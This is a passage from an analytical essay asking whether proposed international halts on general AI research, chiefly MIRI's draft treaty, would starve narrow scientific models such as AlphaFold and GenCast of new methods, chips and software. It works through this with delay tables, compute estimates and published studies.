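- methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its abilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

The article exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and materials science, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. A better way to predict how a drug binds to a protein would easily qualify. But if protein researchers invented a new attention mechanism for that purpose, and language models could use it too, the work might not be exempt.

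The exemption also doesn't protect scientists from the restrictions on chips. If designers had to stop improving AI chips, larger protein models would stay expensive even though research on them was legal.

A division of the treaty's technical body would decide what Article VIII means in practice. It would classify restricted work as either "controlled", which researchers could continue under monitoring, or "banned". Researchers could ask the division for a ruling. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change the boundary immediately, which could make a legal project illegal, but after thirty days the change would need approval from the treaty's executive council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China.

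Countries would also have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. The ban on publishing would greatly affect protein researchers, who usually learn about borrowed methods from published papers.

Under the rule, officials could well restrict research like the original work on FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, because it makes almost any transformer faster to train. They would probably exempt the version that Ran and colleagues adapted for OpenFold3, which mainly helps networks with a table of residue pairs. Protein researchers could then still adapt general methods, but they might have fewer new ones to work with.

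In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues describe a wider ban than the article itself does, one that would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. They hope to cause "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but accept that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Most of the methods that AlphaFold 2 borrowed came from inside AI, so a ban could harm biology without restricting any biological research.

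A stricter version of the treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its *Article VIII* restricts improvements to the methods behind frontier models (the most capable general models) if they would make models more capable or more efficient to develop or use. This includes modest improvements and ones that don't lead towards superintelligence. The article also restricts research on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and it has no exemption for specific applications. Protein researchers could still argue that their methods have nothing to do with frontier models, but if they lost that argument, the article wouldn't otherwise protect their work.

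### Enforcing a research ban

Both versions of the ban leave officials to decide exactly what it covers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce such a ban, but Scher deliberately does not specify which research it should cover. The list includes rewards for whistleblowers, AI systems that check a company's code, inspectors who work inside companies, and official review of research plans and papers.

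Some of these measures would apply to scientists whose own work is legal. Scher proposes that organisations declare themselves if they are relatively likely to carry out banned research, for instance because their legal work resembles it. A protein team at Google DeepMind, which also develops Gemini, could need approval for its research plans at the start of a project and for its papers at the end.

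Scher needs such measures because a cap on computation can't stop most small experiments. He cites an analysis by his colleague Peter Barnett of the new methods in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or with about 10^21 operations in total. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring would begin at ten times that number of operations. Scher doesn't know of any way to find every computer cluster that small.

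He estimates informally that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. He doesn't estimate how much legal research would also disappear, but he warns that badly designed restrictions could cause collateral damage. Researchers might avoid a legal project if they were unsure how officials would classify it, especially if a mistake could send them to prison.

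### The 2017 paper

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the ban with an example that protein researchers also know well. In *Why a research ban?*, on their book's website, they write that "a single paper in 2017" started the whole revolution in language models by describing an algorithm that made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips. They don't name the paper, but the description fits *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. Scher and colleagues make the same point and name the transformer.

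Yudkowsky and Soares fear that another such discovery would let people train dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, and even that would probably fail. Nobody knows whether it would take one more breakthrough or five to reach that point. They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms, but they believe that a ban on publishing new ones would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest.

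AlphaFold 2 and ESM-2 both drew on "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. MIRI's staff cite this paper as a reason to ban research, yet it also helped produce the science tools that their draft is supposed to protect. A ban could still be justified if another breakthrough could lead to human extinction, because losing some protein models would be far less serious. But a ban strict enough to stop the next transformer would probably also hold back narrow science to some extent.

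### A slowdown at the largest laboratories

Some people inside the AI companies want to be able to slow down without banning any research. In a 2026 statement quoted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, staff at the major Western AI laboratories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to do AI research. These staff include the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

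The statement is a request for the means to slow down, so nothing would stop immediately if governments accepted it. It also concerns AI systems that improve AI, whereas human researchers developed AlphaFold 2, ESM-2 and SimpleFold. Universities and the companies' own protein teams could continue to invent and publish methods.

A broader pause could affect science more. If Google stopped training general models but continued its other research, scientists would lose only future versions of Gemini and Gemma. If it stopped all AI research, its work on proteins would end too. Under either policy, a company that expected to earn less from general AI might cut its science budget, or it might move some researchers from general models to narrow ones.

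### Would a halt have stopped the borrowed methods?

The table compares what each proposal would have done, if governments had adopted it before 2015, to four methods that protein researchers later borrowed. The last column shows what would have happened if the large technology companies had paused all their AI research.

| Method | Approximate operations | MIRI's caps | MIRI's research ban | Full pause at large companies |
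|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, 2015 | 10^19 | Allowed | Unclear | Stopped |
| Transformer, 2017 | 2 × 10^19 | Allowed | Probably stopped, if officials saw its potential | Stopped |
| BERT, 2018 | at most 3 × 10^20 | Allowed | Probably stopped | Stopped |
| Image diffusion, 2020 | below 10^21 | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The transformer's developers trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and assumed that each performed 9.5 trillion operations per second. That gives:

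8 × 9.5 × 10^12 × 302,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 operations

This is about 1/430 of the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval and about 1/43,000 of the level at which it prohibits training. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100 chips would perform the same number of operations in less than half an hour.

The other three figures are rougher, but the result would hold even if each were several times too low. BERT's larger version, for instance, has 340 million parameters, and its training covered at most about 130 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to less than 3 × 10^20 operations.

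Everybody used less computation in 2017, so a cap from that time would probably have been much lower than the limits from 2025. But a cap strict enough to stop the transformer would also have stopped the best translation systems it outperformed, because they took more computation to train.

A cap could still have hidden the value of a method. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that some of the most important methods give different benefits at different scales. Under a strict cap, language researchers might never have learned how well the transformer works in very large models. Protein researchers didn't need to know that, since Jumper was already building an attention-based part of AlphaFold 2 in October 2018, well before anyone had trained a language model with close to 10^24 operations.

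The results for the research ban are much less certain because they depend on what officials would have understood at the time. BERT is the easiest case to judge, since its developers wanted one network that others could adapt to many language tasks and could hardly have called it a specific application. Image diffusion had a more limited purpose, and few people in 2020 would have seen it as a step towards superintelligence.

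Residual networks and the transformer are harder cases. The Microsoft team was mainly trying to classify photographs, but skip connections made very deep networks of all kinds easier to train, and transformers use them too. The transformer's developers were working on translation, which sounds like a specific application, but they also greatly reduced the computation needed for good results, which is one of Article VIII's grounds for restriction. An official in 2017 could have defended either permitting or restricting the work. Scher himself writes that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to.

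Online commenters on MIRI's draft have suggested clearer rules, but these would give opposite results for the transformer. One rule would require researchers to declare a specific task, such as predicting protein interactions. The translation team could easily have done this, so the ban would have allowed the discovery that Yudkowsky and Soares most want to prevent. Another rule would ban any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. This would have banned both the transformer and residual networks, and the protein researchers who borrowed them could have supplied the evidence against both.

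The same problem would arise with almost any rule. Protein researchers can borrow a method from translation or image recognition only if it works outside its original field, and methods that work in many fields are also more likely to improve general AI. Officials could exempt methods that help with images or molecules but not with language or reasoning. That exemption might have covered diffusion in 2020, but it would not have covered attention.

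The last column depends mostly on where people worked. Ho, Jain and Abbeel worked on image diffusion at the University of California, Berkeley, but the other three methods came from Microsoft or Google. A pause that covered only the largest training runs would have allowed all four methods. A full pause would have stopped work on three of them at those companies, though the researchers might have moved to universities and continued.

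### Can medical AI be separated from general AI?

Supporters of tool AI, such as Aguirre, think governments can restrict general systems and still get most of the benefits of AI. Some point out that AlphaFold is quite different from the language models that worry them, so governments could slow work on those models while speeding up work on systems like AlphaFold. Scher and colleagues seem to agree, since they exempt drug discovery and encourage research on it.

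Opponents of a slowdown think this would give up too much. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) supports faster AI development largely because he expects it to help billions of people alive today through quicker medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider range of products. (He is not the Barnett whom Scher cites.) If most of those benefits came from narrow models, governments could halt general AI without losing much.

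Some people who favour faster development argue that narrow models can't deliver most of the benefits of AI. In their view, general AI is both useful and dangerous because it could do almost any job. An AI agent that could do the work of researchers, engineers and managers would speed up science far more than AlphaFold does, but it could also cause much more harm if it had bad goals or bad users. Limiting what the agent can do to make it safe would therefore make it less useful.

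They also argue that medicine depends on more than good predictions. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners needed other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production. By the same reasoning, a better model of proteins can't cure a disease without factories, hospitals and clinical trials. This is a good reason not to expect too much from AlphaFold, but general AI would face many of the same delays. Even if agents designed the factories, somebody would still have to build them, and clinical trials would still take time to show whether a drug was safe.

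The two sides are partly talking about different things. Supporters of tool AI are right that AlphaFold is a separate system from general AI. It can't write software or plan an attack, and governments could ban every chatbot without affecting it. But it draws on the same research as general AI, and TxGemma and C2S-Scale are themselves built on general-purpose language models. Opponents of a halt mostly compare AlphaFold with future agents that could do a scientist's whole job. Even if they are right that such agents would achieve more, AlphaFold could still be worth having without them.

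MIRI's position is closer to its opponents' than the exemptions in its draft suggest. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* considers how someone might build a powerful medical AI as safely as possible. A weak AI would first extract the medical facts from medical papers, leaving out anything about human psychology, programming or the wider world. Developers would then train a second AI on those facts alone and stop at the first sign of danger. MIRI thinks this might produce cures for cancer and many disorders of ageing before any warning signs appeared.

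But MIRI doesn't think an AI could keep improving at medicine and remain narrow. Some medical problems require general intelligence, so a system that became good enough at them would eventually become generally smarter. Training it only on medicine would delay the danger, because learning subjects such as programming and human psychology would make it dangerous sooner. MIRI would trust only a handful of people to run such a project, and would prefer that nobody try.

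This argument is about AI that reasons about medicine as a scientist does. Nothing in AlphaFold 2's results suggests that greater accuracy made it better at anything outside molecular biology. The argument applies more naturally to systems such as Agentic-Tx, in which Gemini plans an investigation and chooses the tools. However, a narrow model that designed viruses well could help somebody make a weapon, so it would need separate rules.

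Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that their proposed agreement would mean losing useful AI abilities, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify it. They point out that governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents and other risks that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a million could accept everything they say about training methods and still reject the agreement, because many people would die if new medicines were long delayed.

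## Whether narrow science would run short of methods

Scientists would keep every published method after a halt, but a strict halt could prevent new ones from being invented. History gives considerable support to people who expect a shortage. The protein models made large gains with ideas from image recognition, translation and image generation, and hardly anyone developing those ideas was thinking about proteins. Their usefulness was also hard to predict, since a biologist choosing which computer science to protect in 2016 would not have picked machine translation.

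Exempting the useful methods wouldn't solve this, because scientists learn which ones are useful only by trying them. If one general method in fifty turns out to matter to biology, somebody has to work on all fifty to find it. Experts have also misjudged whole fields. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues recall in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that researchers neglected deep learning for decades, for reasons that proved misguided, while industry invested in hand-written expert systems.

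The loss might also compound, because a halt on methods research would break a feedback loop between deep learning and the sciences that use it. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, call deep learning a "general method of invention", an idea they trace to a 1957 study of hybrid corn. The technique in that study could breed many new varieties, each suited to local conditions, but it worked only on corn, whereas deep learning aids discovery in many sciences. Scientists who apply it run into problems that prompt improvements in the method, and those improvements then help other sciences.

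So a halt on methods research would do some harm to narrow science. How much depends on how long existing methods would be enough, and on whether scientists are limited by a lack of new methods.

### How long a method takes to reach proteins

For each of five methods, the table lists its publication, an early use on proteins, and a later use in a prominent structure predictor. The early uses are the Chicago group's contact maps; Facebook's first protein language model, which used both the transformer and BERT's training task; Namrata Anand and Tudor Achim's protein-design model, posted in 2022; and Bose and colleagues' design model FoldFlow, posted in 2023.

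| Method | Published | Early use on proteins | Delay in months | Prominent structure predictor | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks | December 2015 | September 2016 | 9 | AlphaFold, December 2018 | 36 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | April 2019 | 22 | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | 41 |
| BERT | October 2018 | April 2019 | 6 | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | 25 |
| Image diffusion | June 2020 | May 2022 | 23 | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | 47 |
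| Flow matching | October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 | SimpleFold, September 2025 | 35 |

Each date is when the paper first appeared online or, for the first two AlphaFolds, when the CASP results came out. The average delay is 14 months to the early use and 37 months to the prominent predictor. Some of the methods may have had an earlier, more obscure use, which would shorten the first delay.

These delays give a rough idea of what would happen after a halt. Suppose governments stopped all research on general-purpose methods, which is stricter than most proposals, and that useful methods had until then appeared at a steady rate of r per year. A method can still reach proteins t years after the halt only if its delay is longer than t. Therefore:

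arrivals per year = r × (share of methods with a delay longer than t)

Two of the five methods, the transformer and image diffusion, took more than a year to be applied to proteins. So one year after the halt, first uses on proteins would occur at 40 per cent of the old rate. The next table gives the rate at other times.

| Time after the halt | First uses on proteins | Uses in prominent predictors |
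|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 80% | 100% |
| 1 year | 40% | 100% |
| 2 years | 0% | 100% |
| 3 years | 0% | 40% |
| 4 years | 0% | 0% |

The number of methods still to come is r multiplied by the average delay. The five methods appeared over almost seven years, so r is about 0.7 per year. That leaves about one method yet to reach a first use (0.7 × 1.2 years) and about two yet to reach a prominent predictor (0.7 × 3.1 years). On these assumptions, the best structure predictors would keep improving with borrowed methods for two or three years, and the supply would run out after four years.

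The zeros are the least trustworthy numbers here because the projection counts only methods that succeeded early enough to be in the table. It leaves out, for example, a method from 2018 that first helps a biologist in 2035.

The delays also depend on which paper one counts from. Translation researchers were using attention in 2014, and Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues brought diffusion into machine learning in 2015. Counting from those papers raises the average delay to first use from 14 months to 34. Diffusion was available for seven years before anyone used it on protein structures, so other methods of that age may still be untried in narrow science.

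There is also a bias in the other direction. Bianchini and colleagues describe a possible "fishing-out" effect, in which researchers try the most promising combinations of ideas first and later ones yield less. If this effect is real, the untried methods are on average worse than the five in the table. The projection is a fair guide to the first few years after a halt, but it is almost no use for a halt lasting decades.

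### The backlog in other sciences

Nobody has counted the published methods that scientists have yet to try, but several groups have measured how quickly scientists adopt machine learning. They found that most of science is well behind computer science.

In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined 522,248 papers that cite any of 1,629 foundation models, which are large trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. They used a language model to classify each citation from the surrounding sentences, according to whether the scientists had used the foundation model, trained it further or only mentioned it, and then corrected for the language model's errors. Counting every citation as a use would have overstated adoption by 160 per cent.

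By 2024, about 1.1 per cent of scientific publications used such a model without modifying it, and another 0.3 per cent adapted one. The models were on average 3.3 years old in chemistry and linguistics, 5.8 in materials science and 6.0 in physics. If developers released no more models, physicists could keep moving to newer ones at their present pace for about six years.

Scientists also use small models. Nearly three-quarters of the models they adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of those that developers built had at least a billion. Trišović and colleagues think scientists would benefit from using larger models. They report that papers using a model ten times larger receive 1.2 times as many citations, after allowing for field and year. But laboratories that can run large models may also have more money and better-known authors. For some tasks,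 such as predicting the effects of mutations, a small model is the better choice.

A lack of skills may explain part of the delay. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* describes a study by Gao and Wang of nearly 75 million papers from 1960 to 2019. In most disciplines, they found a sizeable gap between how much AI could help and how well scientists were trained to use it. Scientists who can't yet use existing methods would not be held back by a lack of new ones for some time.

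Protein modellers probably have a smaller backlog of good methods to try than physicists do, because they took up every method in the delay table within two years.

What scientists take from computer science matters, as well as how fast they take it. In *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026), Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues searched four families of open-access journals for terms such as "deep learning" and "pre-trained model". Of the 6,956 natural-science papers they could analyse, 1,833 reused a trained model. Scientists adapted the model to a new task in 1,329 of those papers and rebuilt one from its published description in only 50.

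The exact counts are uncertain because a language model did the sorting and the team checked only 20 of its answers by hand, while writing the prompts. The difference between 1,329 and 50 is too large for that to matter much. Most of these scientists rely on somebody else's weights, and few build new networks from papers as DeepMind did, so a halt would affect them mainly through the supply of new weights.

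Estimates of how far AI has spread vary widely because researchers count different things. A study covered in the review *From inference to prediction* (2026) found AI in more than 98 per cent of 333 research fields by 2021, but a field can count even if it has very few AI papers. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) puts the share of works using AI methods in 2024 at 10.7 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4 per cent in the life sciences and 3.8 per cent in the health sciences. These shares are higher than Trišović's partly because they include all AI methods, not only large reusable models.

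Computer science has supplied other disciplines with general-purpose tools for decades, according to *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (2026). It's less clear whether those disciplines become independent once they have the tools. Bianchini and colleagues collected 260,459 deep learning publications from 1990 to 2018 and checked which had appeared in journals or proceedings that also count as computer science. The share of life science publications in such venues fell from about 70 per cent to about 20 per cent. They conclude that biologists first needed computer scientists as close partners and later made the methods part of their own research.

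In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) reported a less reassuring result. They searched the abstracts of about 77 million papers in 20 fields for AI terms and found that the share containing them grew about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022. They then compared the papers' content using numerical summaries of each title and abstract. As AI spread through a field, the field's AI papers became more like AI papers in computer science and less like its other work.

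The two findings can both be true, because a biologist may publish in a biology journal and still write a paper that reads like computer science. If so, the falling share in Bianchini's data shows that biologists can use deep learning without working alongside computer scientists, but not that they could do without new ideas from them.

### Binding, moving structures and RNA

A shortage of methods would matter less if scientists were already short of something else, such as experimental data in protein research. The most recent tests of whether protein research is short of data have had mixed results.

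Predictions of single-protein structures have little room left to improve. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report almost no improvement from CASP15 to CASP16 (2024). They think most predictions already agree with experiment about as well as the uncertainty in the experiments allows. Neither a new method nor more data can raise measured accuracy much beyond that limit.

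RNA structure is still hard to predict. Nearly all predictions for the 42 RNA targets were poor when there was no related structure to copy from, and the best deep learning entries did no better than older approaches. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely cause is the small number of known RNA structures, though RNA may also be inherently harder to predict. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* also links accuracy to the available structures, and ranks automated methods below the best human experts. In *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16*, a participating team says that RNA training data is scarce and that new network designs are needed too.

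Data on molecules that move are scarce, even for testing. CASP16 had too few such targets for firm conclusions, and predictions of alternative shapes were mostly inaccurate. For two of the round's 101 targets, both collections of shapes, the experimenters had only indirect measurements and no atomic coordinates. A new training method can't replace the missing measurements, although physics simulations might supply approximate coordinates.

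The best evidence concerns how proteins bind small molecules. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 complexes of proteins and small molecules, all released after the models' training cutoff. For each complex, the researchers found the most similar one in the training data, comparing both the binding pocket and the position of the molecule in it. All four models did well on complexes that resembled a training example and much worse on the others.

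Their result also casts doubt on AlphaFold 3's success on PoseBusters. By their measure, 87 per cent of the complexes in that test closely resemble something in the training data. They also tried copying the molecule's position from the nearest training example, with a small adjustment to make it fit. On familiar complexes, this method's accuracy was quite close to AlphaFold 3's when they judged only the molecule's position.

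Škrinjar and colleagues have two findings on whether data or methods are to blame, and they point in different directions:

- The models did better on molecules with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, such as the cofactors that many enzymes use. This suggests that more examples help.
- Boltz-2, which had more than 25,000 additional PDB entries to learn from, was no better than Boltz-1 on unfamiliar complexes. This suggests that more examples alone aren't enough.

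The additional entries may have lacked variety. Laboratories often study the same protein with a series of similar drugs, so the PDB can grow a lot without becoming much more varied. When researchers retrained a copy of AlphaFold 2, the variety of the data mattered more than the quantity. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the field needs both more diverse data and better network designs. Drug companies hold many unpublished structures, and a consortium called OpenBind plans to produce new ones on a large scale.

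Other tests provide some evidence against the claim that these models mostly memorise. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* covers new molecules that bind to one coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 put 92 per cent of them in the right part of the binding site, compared with 80 per cent for a conventional docking program, and the models could reproduce the positions of molecules unlike those they had trained on. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single protein, and placing a molecule in the right part of the site is an easy standard to meet.

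*MIRAGE* (2026) examines how strongly molecules bind to proteins rather than where. In its main comparison, the model's accuracy depended on whether the protein's family was familiar, and hardly at all on whether the molecule was. If this holds more widely, laboratories that want better predictions of binding strength should measure neglected protein families before measuring more drugs on the usual ones.

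A better method can make up for missing data, as AlphaFold 2 showed, so a shortage of data doesn't settle the argument about a halt. But AlphaFold 2 also had billions of protein sequences, and no comparable record exists of which drugs fit which proteins. Somebody may invent a method that needs far fewer examples of binding, but for now RNA and binding researchers have plenty of recent methods and too few varied structures, so new measurements look like the safer investment.

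### Weather forecasts and gene activity

Proteins might be an unusual case, so this section also looks at models from two other sciences. GenCast, which Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2024, forecasts the weather up to 15 days ahead. It uses diffusion, a method taken from image generation, including the version by Karras and colleagues that AlphaFold 3 also used. GenCast starts from random noise across the globe and turns it into a possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later, then repeats the process. Different noise gives a different forecast, so forecasters can run the model many times to estimate how likely a storm is.

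GenCast's network is a transformer in which each point on a mesh around the Earth draws on nearby points. The team had to design the mesh and use noise suited to a sphere because the Earth, unlike a photograph, has no edges. GenCast learned from 40 years of weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had reconstructed from observations and a physics model. On data from 2019, it was more accurate than the centre's own set of forecasts on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures.

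In 2021, Avsec and colleagues at DeepMind and the biotechnology company Calico published Enformer, a model that predicts gene activity from DNA sequence. Its history resembles AlphaFold's. The earlier model Basenji2 used dilated convolutions, as the first AlphaFold did, and could use DNA up to about 20,000 letters from a gene. Enformer replaced most of the convolutions with attention and extended that distance to about 100,000 letters. The correlation between predicted and measured activity across human genes rose from 0.81 to 0.85. When the team swapped attention back to dilated convolutions, accuracy fell at every model size they tried.

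Like AlphaFold, Enformer and GenCast depended on general methods, some design work for the subject, and data that public bodies had spent decades collecting. Borrowing the methods took longer, however. Enformer appeared as a preprint 46 months after the transformer, and GenCast 42 months after image diffusion, although other groups had tried diffusion on weather a little earlier. Google researchers worked on both models, so their overlap in methods with AlphaFold is unsurprising. Two examples are too few to establish what is normal across science, but they give no reason to think proteins are a special case.

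Scientists also invent methods of their own by thinking about a particular subject, as they did with GenCast's mesh and AlphaFold 2's triangle updates. Sometimes such methods become general. In 2017 Justin Gilmer and colleagues at Google described "message passing" as a way to predict the properties of small molecules. In this method, each atom in a molecule repeatedly exchanges information with its neighbours. Researchers now use message passing on many kinds of networks, and GenCast uses a closely related method to move information between its mesh and the latitude-longitude grid.

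If general-purpose deep learning research halted but narrow scientific work continued, scientists would still invent new methods. But most of the methods they have invented so far are adapted from general ones. Invariant point attention is a form of attention, and triangle multiplication began as a substitute for attention that needed less computation. Without new general methods, scientists could keep recombining the old ones for a long time, but probably with smaller gains.

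### Software and chips

Narrow models also rely on software and chips made for wider use.

| Model | Software framework | Chips used for training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | TensorFlow | 128 Google TPU v3 cores |
| Enformer | TensorFlow | 64 Google TPU v3 cores |
| ESM-2, 15 billion parameters | PyTorch | 512 Nvidia graphics processors |
| GenCast | JAX | 32 Google TPU v5 chips |

Google developed TensorFlow and JAX, and Meta started PyTorch, which has belonged to a non-profit foundation since 2022. All three are free, and anyone may copy and change the code. Scientists could keep using them after a halt, but somebody would still have to fix faults and adapt the code to new chips. Companies pay many of the people who do this work because their own products need it, including some, such as search and advertising, that have little to do with general AI.

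Chips are harder to replace because designing one costs a great deal before any are sold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design costs $1 billion. Recovering that takes $1,000 per chip if customers buy a million, but $50,000 per chip if only scientists buy them and they want 20,000.

A sudden fall in commercial demand might help scientists at first, because companies would have more chips than they needed and prices for chips and rented computing time would probably drop. Later the effect would reverse, as manufacturers released fewer new designs and the old chips wore out. How far demand fell would depend on what the halt covered. A cap on training, for example, would still let companies run their existing models, which takes a lot of computing power.

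Chipmakers could also sell to customers outside general AI. Nvidia developed its graphics processors mainly for video games, and in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky trained a famous image-recognition network on two gaming cards. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's argument that deep learning revived in the 2010s largely because chips suited to parallel calculation happened to be available, which she calls a "hardware lottery". Games, films and engineering simulations would still need such chips after a halt, though their demand might not pay for chip progress at the present rate.

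Most scientists could manage with slower progress in chips. In 2024, about two-fifths of the models scientists adopted had fewer than 100 million parameters, and a single ordinary graphics processor can run a model of that size. Slower progress would much sooner affect groups that train large models from scratch, as Meta did with ESM-2.

### Methods research without general AI as its aim

Even if narrow science needs new methods, they don't have to come from people trying to build general AI. The five methods in the delay table were invented for more limited purposes, such as translation and image generation.

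Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that aiming at AGI makes research worse, and that the field should pursue many specific goals by many routes. Researchers disagree about what AGI means, so it is hard to test whether a result brings it nearer. If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right, giving up the goal might even produce a wider variety of methods, which biologists should want if they can't predict which methods they will need. However, theirs is a position paper, and they offer arguments and examples without measuring whether projects aimed at AGI yield fewer useful methods.

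The dates offer some support, since all five methods appeared before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the enormous rise in spending on general models that followed. A smaller and less ambitious field was enough to produce them. But methods developed during that boom may not have reached narrow science yet, since several of the five took two years to be applied to proteins and longer to appear in the best predictors. So far, the boom's clearest contributions to science have been trained models such as Gemma and systems that write software.

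The difficulty is paying for the research. Inventing a method can take little computing power, as the transformer did, but it takes skilled people, and companies that hope to build AGI employ many of them. A company that gave up that hope would still want better translation, image search and speech recognition, and would pay for some of the same research. Governments could pay for more of it, and universities can do it, as Berkeley showed by developing the modern form of image diffusion. But public funders would have to support a lot of work on photographs and sentences without knowing which parts biologists would later need.
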